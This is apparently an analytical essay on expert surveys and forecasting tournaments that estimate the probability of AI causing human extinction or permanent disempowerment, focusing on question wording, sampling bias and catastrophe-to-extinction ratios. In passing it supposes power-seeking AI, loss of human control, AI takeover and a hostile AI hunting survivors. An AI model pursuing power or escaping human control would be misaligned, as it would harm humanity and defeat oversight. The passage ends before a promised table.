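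The comparison between 2023 and 2024 is also uncertain, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10% and only a few answers kept the combined median at 10%. A slight change in who replied could have produced the doubling without any researcher becoming more worried. The sample may also have gaps that make the overall direction of its bias unclear. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws its list from.

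In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to give a reason. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Grace believes that few people decline for such reasons, but twelve replies from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to establish that. As a better test, she suggests paying some of the people invited much more than $50. If the extra money brought in many more respondents and they were no less worried, the case for a serious bias would be much weaker.

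### Polls that reused the phrase in 2026

Several polls in 2026 followed ESPAI in combining extinction with disempowerment, but their results can't extend the ESPAI series. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled only 50 Nordic researchers. Even if the newspaper had chosen them at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. In February, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many of them work on the problem because they already consider it serious, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Kauk put ESPAI's general wording to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among the researchers ESPAI surveyed. Kauk thinks the models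 were probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

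## How the wording of the question changes the answer

In other parts of ESPAI, wording can change the answers a lot. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would reach a given probability, and others how probable it would be by a given year. Grace and colleagues report that the first group's answers put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. Respondents also gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although occupations seem to consist of tasks. But when AI Impacts added biased AI to the examples in a question about safety research, the answers hardly changed.

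For the questions about very bad outcomes, Grace and colleagues give these results:

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-category, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Direct, general wording | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | — |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Direct, loss-of-control wording | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | — |
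| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Direct, hundred-year wording | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

### Loss of control compared with all causes

In both years, respondents gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control" AI, but 5% for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. To be consistent, a respondent who gives 10% for loss of control has to give at least 10% for AI advances of any kind, because the general wording covers loss of control along with every other cause.

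In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of rating a specific event as more likely than a broader one that includes it. No ESPAI respondent visibly made this mistake, because each saw only one wording. Grace called the 2022 result "weirdly more" and suggested it might have arisen because different people answered the two wordings and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. That explanation was reasonable at the time. The means differed by 4.8 points, but with so few answers the standard error of the difference was 2.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve.

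The 2023 survey repeated the comparison with more than six times as many people. The means differed by 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Grace's point about the medians still holds, however. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was 51% for the loss-of-control wording and 47% for the general wording. Because these shares fall on either side of 50%, a difference of four points was enough to double the median.

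The wording effect must be at least as large as the 3.2-point gap, because consistent respondents would not have given the narrower question, about loss of control, a higher mean than the broader one. Its exact size depends on how much danger respondents see in other causes, which ESPAI does not ask. If those causes made up a quarter of the risk, the loss-of-control mean should have been about 12%, and the wording would have added about seven points. When Kauk asked language models for the most likely cause, 88% of their answers named loss of control, but researchers may see more danger in misuse. Portfolio reports that in 2024 about 70% of researchers thought dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said this about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

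The extra probability seems to come mainly from people who were already worried. The middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points for the loss-of-control wording and 19 for the general one. Given the round numbers people commonly answer with, these widths fit ranges of 1% to 30% and 1% to 20%. So the least worried quarter gave 1% or less in both groups, while the most worried quarter gave at least 30% with the loss-of-control wording and at least 20% with the general one.

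One possible reason is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, so it seems more likely. Another is that some respondents may have taken the loss of control as given. The question is about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction", and a hurried reader could take this to mean that humans will be unable to control AI. Suppose a respondent sees a 30% chance of losing control and a 40% chance that extinction or disempowerment follows if we do. The correct answer is 12%, but she would answer 40% if she misread the question this way. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which could show how common this misreading is.

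It is unclear whether the pattern continued in 2024, when the mean answer to the general wording was almost the same as the mean for all three wordings combined. If AI Impacts divided respondents as it did in 2023, the other two wordings together had a mean of about 18.1%. That could reflect a higher mean for the loss-of-control wording and a lower one for the hundred-year wording, or nearly equal means for all three.

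### The hundred-year limit

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general wording lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. The mean moved in the direction consistency requires, because an outcome cannot be more likely within 100 years than at any time. However, the difference in means is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, or about two and a half standard errors, which is stronger evidence that the added words lowered the answers.

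If the difference reflects what respondents believe, they place almost nine tenths of the risk within the next hundred years. That is plausible for people who give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and expect any danger to come soon afterwards. It fits less well with their forecast for the full automation of labor, which they give a 50% chance of happening by 2116. Someone who thought the danger would begin only with full automation would place about half of the risk more than a hundred years away.

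The time limit seems to have made little difference to the most worried respondents. The middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points, which fits a range from 0.1% to 20%. With that range, the most worried quarter gave 20% or more, as with the general wording, but the least worried quarter gave 0.1% or less instead of 1% or less. People who think AI is likely to end humanity may expect it to happen within decades, so a 100-year limit would exclude almost nothing they have in mind.

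### The five-category question compared with the direct question

If extinction and disempowerment both count as extremely bad, the worst category of the five-category question should include every outcome in the direct question, and possibly others, so its mean should normally be at least as high. In 2023, however, its mean was 9%, while the mean for the general wording of the direct question was 16.2%. Different samples cannot explain the gap, because nearly everyone who answered the direct question had already answered the five-category question. Chance cannot explain it either, because the gap would be more than eight times its standard error even if the answers to the five-category question were as spread out as their mean allows.

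But both medians are 5%, and Grace and colleagues suggest from this closeness that most of the probability on "extremely bad" may refer to extinction or similar disempowerment. This holds only if respondents treated the direct question's outcomes as part of the worst category. The means show that, on average, they cannot have done so consistently, so subtracting one answer from the other would not measure the probability they put on lesser harms.

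#### The assumption that HLMI will exist

Only the five-category question assumes that HLMI will exist, so the answer to the direct question should usually be lower. It would be higher only for a respondent who thinks AI is more likely to end humanity if HLMI never exists than if it does.

For example, suppose a respondent thinks there is an 80% chance that HLMI will exist, and a 9% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if it does. Futures with HLMI can then contribute at most 0.8 × 9%, or 7.2 points, to her answer to the direct question. To reach 16.2%, she would need another 9 points from futures without HLMI. Those futures have only a 20% chance, so she would have to put the risk in them at 45%.

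The risk without HLMI could be high because weaker AI might end humanity before anyone could build HLMI. But few people are likely to put the risk at 45% in futures without HLMI and at most 9% in futures with it. The assumption therefore makes the gap harder to explain.

#### Equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, described partition dependence, people's tendency to give probabilities closer to equal shares among the categories offered. With five categories, an equal share is 20%. If every respondent moved a fifth of the way towards 20%, someone who believed 50% would answer 44%, and someone who believed 5% would answer 8%. A group whose average belief was 16.2% would give a mean of about 17%. Partition dependence with five categories would therefore raise the mean, not reduce it to 9%.

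Partition dependence explains the gap better if it also affects the direct question. That question has two possible results (AI causes extinction or disempowerment, or it does not), so an equal split gives each 50%. A respondent with no real idea might therefore answer 50% there but give 20% to the worst of five categories. Their answer to the direct question would be 30 points higher, so if 24% of respondents did this, they would produce the whole 7.2-point gap.

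At most a fifth of respondents could have answered 50% to the direct question, since at most a quarter gave more than 20% and about one in twenty gave 70% or more. Even that assumes nobody answered 30% or 40%. A more believable figure of 5 in every hundred would account for 1.5 points of the gap. Partition dependence could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

#### Disempowerment as a lesser harm

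Some respondents may think humanity could lose control of its future without the result being extremely bad. Someone who expects machines to run the world and treat people well might count this as disempowerment in the direct question, but as "on balance bad", or even "on balance good", in the five-category question. That person could consistently give a higher probability in answer to the direct question than to the "extremely bad" category.

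To explain the whole gap, such outcomes would have to make up at least 7.2 of the 16.2 points, or 44% of the mean for the direct question. The share would have to be larger if respondents also put outcomes other than extinction and disempowerment in the worst category. Even 44% is a lot for a question that specifies disempowerment as permanent and as severe as extinction. This explanation predicts a gap in the observed direction and may well account for some of it, but we cannot tell how much from the published averages.

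#### Why the gap grew

None of the three explanations easily accounts for the change from 2022 to 2023 either. The two questions stayed the same, but the gap between their mean answers grew from 1.7 to 7.2 points because the mean for the five-category question fell and the mean for the general wording did not. The increase is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

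In 2023, half of the respondents first answered a new set of questions about more everyday dangers, which might have led them to put less probability on the worst category. But for this to explain the entire fall from 14% to 9%, that half would have had to give a mean of about 4% while the other half stayed at 14%. An effect that large seems unlikely. AI Impacts chose the half at random, so comparing the two halves' answers can show whether there was any effect.

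The best test of these explanations is to compare each person's two answers, whereas Grace and colleagues compare the overall results for the two questions. If guessing is important, many people who answered 50% to the direct question should have put about 20% in the worst category. If respondents see disempowerment as a lesser harm, those who gave higher answers to the direct question should have put a lot of probability in the other categories, particularly "on balance bad". The 2023 data are public, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces a report by Tom Adamczewski with open-source code for analyzing them.

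### Asking for odds of "1 in X"

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), a report on a forecasting tournament, includes an experiment in which wording had a much larger effect. The participants were college graduates, not AI researchers. According to Grace, one group read the odds of some rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave its own estimates in the form "1 in X". Its estimates of the risk of extinction were lower than the estimates people gave when asked in another way by a factor of nearly a million, enough to turn a 5% risk into about 1 in 20 million.

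The group received the examples and the new format together, so the result does not show which mattered more. Either could have a strong effect. When people answer in percentages, 1% looks small, though it is 3,000 times the chance of death by lightning given in the example. Someone who has just read that example and has to fill in "1 in X" may feel that 1 in 100 is far too high.

Grace doubts that this undermines ESPAI. She argues that people with tiny probabilities in mind would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her argument works if people already have a figure and have to convert it into a percentage, but the experiment raises the possibility that many have no figure until they see the scale in the question. In that case, answers of 5%, 10% and 50% could all depend on the percentage format, and respondents who didn't write 0% might still give odds of one in a million if asked for odds instead.

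She also points out that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. That is a good reason not to assume that it would be equally large among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' training may make them less sensitive to the format. But even a much weaker effect would change ESPAI's result. A reduction of one order of magnitude, instead of nearly six, would take the median from 5% to 0.5%.

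Grace adds that if examples of rare events had a lasting effect in lowering people's estimates, those who had thought more about AI would tend to give lower estimates, since they would have come across such examples, but they tended to give higher ones. This is only weak evidence against a lasting effect, because worried people may think about AI more, and a researcher can think about AI for years without comparing its risks to those of rare events such as lightning strikes.

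Her most convincing point is that lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. People know roughly how often lightning kills because it happens every year, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. The lightning example may have pulled the graduates towards a number that has nothing to do with AI. That wouldn't make the percentages more reliable, though. The experiment shows that at least one of the two ways of asking gives very misleading answers, but not which one. AI Impacts could give a random group of its own respondents the same examples and format to see whether their answers change.

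Comparing different surveys cannot replace such an experiment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of ESPAI's general wording at a Harvard University event and had people choose from ranges of probability. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The format may have contributed, but the question also included an added remark about "unimpeded" AI, the survey took place more than two years later, and the respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

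### Whether the framing exaggerates the risk

Some researchers invited to take ESPAI object to its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American that the way the questions are framed promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

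Dietterich objects in particular to questions that ask respondents to assume HLMI, because not every researcher thinks anyone will build it. He says almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. This is a fair warning about how people might use the results, since headlines can easily omit the assumption, but the assumption doesn't explain the high answers. The five-category question includes it and had a mean answer of 9% in 2023, while the three wordings of the direct question leave it out and had mean answers of 14% to 19%.

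Van Erven is right that the questions leave the mechanism vague, and two respondents who both answer 10% may have quite different events in mind. But more detail wouldn't necessarily produce lower answers. The loss-of-control wording is the only one that specifies the kind of failure responsible, and it received the highest mean. A full description of how AI might kill everyone should lower a consistent respondent's answer, because each added detail excludes other possibilities, but in practice it might make the outcome seem more likely to respondents.

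It is harder to test whether mentioning extinction at all makes people more worried, because all four questions mention it. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. Portfolio notes that this doesn't contradict ESPAI, since someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still be more concerned about something else. But it shows that ESPAI's figures are weak evidence of how prominent extinction is in researchers' minds when nobody has asked about it.

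Scientific American also mentions that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias.

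Her main reply to doubts about the wording is that different questions produce similar answers. In 2023 three of the four medians were 5% and the fourth was 10%, so she considers the finding of at least a 5% risk "robust across question variants". This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single phrase. But medians can agree because people favor round numbers, and the means differ by a factor of two. All four questions also mention extinction, ask for a percentage and give no odds of other events for comparison, so their agreement doesn't show how the answers would change if AI Impacts changed any of those features.

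Grace also uses the narrower wordings to support the result for the general one. She reasons that if some respondents see at least a 5% risk within a hundred years, and others see at least a 5% risk from one particular cause, the whole group must see at least a 5% risk from all causes over all time. But by the same reasoning, the group should put the risk from all causes at 10% or more, because respondents asked about loss of control alone gave a median of 10%. Those who received the general wording gave 5%, the figure she defends. Either their answers were too low or the answers about loss of control were too high, and the published results don't show which.

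## What respondents had in mind when they answered

In a reply to critics that AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025, Grace accepts that the answers don't separate literal extinction from disempowerment. She adds that there is "some evidence that the fraction is low", meaning the share of their probability that respondents put on literal extinction. If she is right, a typical answer of 5% or 10% is mostly about futures in which people survive.

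### Comments and test interviews

Her evidence is thin. The team read some of the written comments and "noticed a number of respondents" mentioning outcomes as bad or disempowering as extinction. She doesn't say how many, and only a random subset of respondents receives the open questions. She also says that AI researchers often seem to her to express more concern about issues other than extinction, but she calls this observation anecdotal.

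Even a full count of the comments would be hard to use. Respondents who are thinking of people living on under the rule of machines have more reason to explain their reading than those who take the question to be about everyone dying, so the comments could overrepresent the less obvious outcomes. Someone who mentions disempowerment may also still put most of her probability on extinction. But the comments do show that some researchers thought about the second half of the phrase and believed it added something to the question.

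The anecdotal observation is weaker evidence, because a researcher may talk about deepfakes far more often than about extinction and still picture extinction when answering a survey question about the end of humanity.

The think-aloud interviews should be better evidence, because they could show whether "disempowerment" makes people think of a dictator, government by machines, or nothing definite. But Grace and colleagues describe them only as a way of improving the questions, and report no finding about extinction. They do use their question testing to explain why forecasts for automating all occupations are so much later than those for all tasks. They suspect that some people took full automation to require firms to adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. If people can overlook such an explicit instruction, they probably differ even more in how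 they read the undefined term "severe disempowerment".

In another part of the 2023 survey, about 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. Power-seeking AI is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction, so this result is consistent with many respondents having other causes in mind, such as misuse. But they could still have had power-seeking AI in mind, because someone who sees a 20% chance of such systems can also believe there is a 5% chance that they end humanity.

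### Concern about named scenarios

In the 2023 survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, from none to extreme. The table gives the share who chose "substantial" or "extreme" for seven of the scenarios. The 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues and the 2024 figures from Portfolio. The descriptions are shortened from the 2023 survey.

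| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% | 77% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, e.g. engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI systems worsen economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
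| A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe | above 30% | 43% or 46% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | above 30% | 43% or 46% |

Portfolio paraphrases the last two scenarios loosely in Hungarian, so it is uncertain which received 46% and which 43%. One describes a catastrophe caused by AI. The other describes a reduced role for people in decisions, which is closer to disempowerment but needn't be severe or permanent. This pair is the closest ESPAI comes to asking about extinction and disempowerment separately, and in 2024 the ratings were only three points apart. In 2023, Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios from most to least extreme concern, and the catastrophe came seventh and the reduced role tenth. The ratings therefore don't support the idea that researchers mainly fear disempowerment, although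 people could also survive a catastrophe caused by AI and recover.

Respondents who gave high answers to the direct question could also have been thinking of engineered viruses or authoritarian control, two of the more worrying scenarios, although neither involves a machine out of control.

The list doesn't mention extinction, but only 115 respondents added a scenario in 2023. Three quarters of them rated their scenario a substantial or extreme concern. Perhaps the respondents who added nothing felt that the list covered their fears, or didn't want to write out an answer.

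#### Why concern is not a probability

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may seem concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their results cannot separate the two reasons. For example, if two respondents each see a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe within thirty years, one might rate it an "extreme concern" because the catastrophe would be so bad, while the other might rate it "a little concern" because it is unlikely.

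Timing also affects the ratings, because they cover a thirty-year period. False information was already spreading in 2023, so all thirty years count towards its rating. If someone answering in 2024 expects HLMI in 2042 and serious danger a generation later, most of that danger falls after the period ends in 2054. She should still include it in her answer to the general wording of the direct question, which has no time limit.

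Respondents also don't seem to multiply the chance of each outcome by the harm it would do. A 5% chance that eight billion people die is 400 million expected deaths, far more than deepfakes could plausibly cause. Someone who gives extinction 5% and is still more concerned about deepfakes means something other than expected harm by "concern". If her 5% covered extinction and disempowerment together, she may also have been thinking mostly of outcomes in which people survive. The ratings fit both explanations.

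The answers about the pace of progress raise the same difficulty. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 34% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% said faster progress would. Yet 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If the two groups of respondents held similar views, at least 17 in every hundred researchers gave that probability without preferring slower progress. They may not have been thinking of everyone dying, or they may equally have doubted that slower progress would help. Opinion could have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

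*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern separately from severity and likelihood. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top both for severity and when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. But overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. Part of this difference may be due to who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, while everyone chose three top concerns from the full list.

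### The worry that researchers name first

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). The team ran the survey in June and July 2024, between the last two waves of ESPAI, and published its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025.

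The team emailed 99,516 researchers chosen at random from those with AI-related papers on the preprint server arXiv. This group is broader than ESPAI's because it includes social scientists who study AI and researchers from other sciences who use it. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose responses the team analyzed. On that second measure, the rate for ESPAI's 2023 wave was about 14%. Because the O'Donovan survey had a lower response rate and offered no payment, its results are more exposed to bias from who chose to reply, though it isn't clear in which direction.

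Of the people analyzed, 3,718 answered the open question. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into about fifty categories, and could put an answer in up to three. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, gives the full table, which includes these results:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
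| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

No category dominates, and existential risk comes sixteenth. The 3% leaves out some of what ESPAI's direct question covers, because disempowerment and the control of AI have their own categories. The three categories together account for between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers, depending on how many answers the team put in more than one of them. Other answers about very large disasters may be elsewhere in the table. For example, the sample answer for "environment" is about AI worsening climate change "to the point society fails", and a fear that terrorists will use AI to kill everyone could well have gone under malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment.

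#### Whether the 3% contradicts ESPAI

Both results can be true at once. If a hundred researchers all saw a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, but 97 of them worried more about something that was already happening, 3% would name existential risk in response to the open question. Their median answers in ESPAI would still be 10%.

The question format strongly affected the answers in the same survey. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% of the researchers chose misinformation and fake news when they could pick several possible harms from a list, but fewer than 9% named misinformation when an open question asked for the one thing that most worried them. A low share in the open question is therefore compatible with widespread concern, though existential risk would not necessarily have reached 77% on a list.

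The 3% is harder to reconcile with the highest answers in ESPAI. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 25% chance. Even if people like these gave every answer about existential risk, disempowerment or control in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about two thirds of them would have named something else as their greatest worry. The two surveys reached different people, and the most worried may have been more willing to take ESPAI. Some ESPAI respondents may also have given a high probability without worrying much about it, or have been thinking of a dictatorship or a concentration of power, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately.

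Concentration of power was also one of the two concerns raised most often in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The other was AI-assisted progress speeding up out of public view. The interviews were about automating AI research, which naturally raises the question of who would control the results, so they cannot show how often ESPAI's respondents had concentration of power in mind.

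O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the open answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. But the question asked for respondents' single greatest worry, so the answers can't establish that. Tech Brew reports that 51% of respondents to the same survey agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI.

They also criticize ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters and for asking about extinction in a way that reveals little of the diversity or uncertainty in researchers' views. The second criticism is only partly fair, because ESPAI's answers range from 0% to 100%, which shows wide disagreement about how likely the outcome is. But they don't show whether respondents disagree about what the outcome would be, and an open question is better suited to finding that out. Grace defends asking for numbers on the grounds that people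 have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and even rough guesses show that this is false.

### What a shorter phrase leaves out

The title of AI Impacts' January 2024 press release about the 2023 survey mentioned only human extinction. Other summaries from that time, including those on the project's own blog and in a TIME article, covered more of the question.

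| Where | Phrase | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The survey question | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | nothing |
| Blog summary by AI Impacts | "human extinction or similar" | in what way the other outcomes are similar |
| Article in TIME | "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes" | permanence and loss of control |
| Abstract by Grace and colleagues | "outcomes as bad as human extinction" | permanence and loss of control |
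| Press release title | human extinction | every outcome that people survive |

If a summary of the survey question left out the word "permanent", many readers would count a war that killed most of humanity as "similarly severe", even if the survivors rebuilt. If it left out disempowerment, a respondent who answered 10% while thinking almost entirely of people losing control would appear to give a 10% chance that everyone dies.

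The shorter phrase can also mislead readers about causes. Grace suggests that the word "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "permanent and severe human disempowerment". A reader who sees only "extinction" may think of an engineered virus and want tighter control over laboratories. Such control would do little to stop a ruler from using AI to stay in power permanently, or people from gradually handing their decisions to machines.

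In the title of her article, Karanam asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI, and she answers "Our survey suggests not". That answer is broader than her finding, which was that this threat was the greatest worry for only 3% of the researchers surveyed. She writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

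## Studies that define catastrophe and extinction separately

A number of deaths has a fixed meaning, unlike "extremely bad" or "severe disempowerment." Suppose a researcher gives a 12% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance that it kills almost everyone. Subtracting the second from the first gives her 9% probability of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity but leaves many survivors. ESPAI's questions don't allow this subtraction because none of them specifies a number of deaths. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament answered questions about both levels of deaths, and several other studies have described at least one.

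### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held the tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, along with "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The tournament had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

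Among many other questions, participants gave probabilities for two outcomes:

- *Catastrophe*: AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. With a world population of about eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths.
- *Extinction*: AI reduces the number of people alive to fewer than 5,000.

The table gives median answers for the period up to 2100. The figures for AI come from *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the 2023 report on the tournament, and those for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The last column shows the probability of extinction divided by the probability of catastrophe.

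| Group | Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Experts in all fields | any | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | any | 9% | 1% | 11% |

The AI experts and the superforecasters both thought that if AI killed more than a tenth of humanity, many people would probably survive. Outcomes short of extinction account for three quarters of the AI experts' probability of such a catastrophe and about four fifths of the superforecasters'.

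The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the size of the risk than about how much of it was extinction risk. The AI experts' estimate was almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and almost eight times theirs for extinction. But extinction made up a fairly similar share of each group's catastrophe estimate, at 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

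The ratio is far lower for some other dangers. Superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of about 1 in 80. They apparently thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a pathogen catastrophe to kill nearly everyone. One possible reason is that a pathogen spreads less easily once the survivors are few and isolated, while a hostile AI system could keep searching for them.

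#### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio of two medians can differ from the typical respondent's ratio. Suppose three people give catastrophe probabilities of 4%, 12% and 30%, and extinction probabilities of 3%, 1% and 15%, respectively. The median for extinction (3%) is 25% of the median for catastrophe (12%), but the individual ratios are 75%, 8% and 50%, with a median of 50%. The tournament's medians therefore show roughly how the groups' answers compare, but not what share of the catastrophe probability a typical participant assigned to extinction.

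The nine-point gap between the AI experts' two answers also covers outcomes ranging from 800 million deaths to the deaths of all but a few thousand people. Humanity might recover from some of these disasters but not others, and survivors might live permanently under the control of machines. An AI takeover that did not kill many people would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction.

The institute tried to go beyond counting deaths in a follow-up project in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, and asked them about "existential catastrophe". The organizers had wanted the definition to include an "unrecoverable dystopia", but after several interviews with experts they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether one had happened, so they settled on a narrower definition. Without such criteria, two forecasters can give different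 probabilities because they are imagining different events. But criteria based on deaths are the easiest to write down, so precise studies tend to leave out disempowerment.

### How far to trust the tournament's figures

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. A reader who noted this in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that experts who agree to spend months arguing about the end of the world may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That could help explain why they gave higher probabilities. It would be less of a problem for the ratio, which was similar in both groups despite their very different ties to effective altruism.

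The organizers hoped that discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and competed for prizes. Because no one would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction in 2100, the institute also rewarded persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

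*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The format may partly explain this, as some participants later recalled anonymous teammates, hurried notes and replies that took more than a week. The final figures mostly reflect opinions that participants already held when they joined.

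Two other results suggest that the answers partly reflect a general attitude to risk. Participants who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and biological threats, even though knowing a lot about AI is little help in judging pandemics. Participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe and extinction. Their estimates weren't necessarily more accurate, because predicting other people's answers is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

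By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that came about, compared with 24.6% from experts. This is only a modest reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low figures for AI risk, because someone can be wrong about how quickly language models will learn mathematics and still be right about whether they will cause deaths.

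Neither the accuracy results nor the debate tested the ratio between the extinction and catastrophe estimates. Participants in the tournament also gave their answers as percentages. The "1 in X" experiment suggests that this format may have raised the answers, possibly by different factors for the two outcomes.

### Later forecasts for smaller disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel again considered an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time, participants gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans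 at mental and physical work.

They also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The table shows the experts' median answers.

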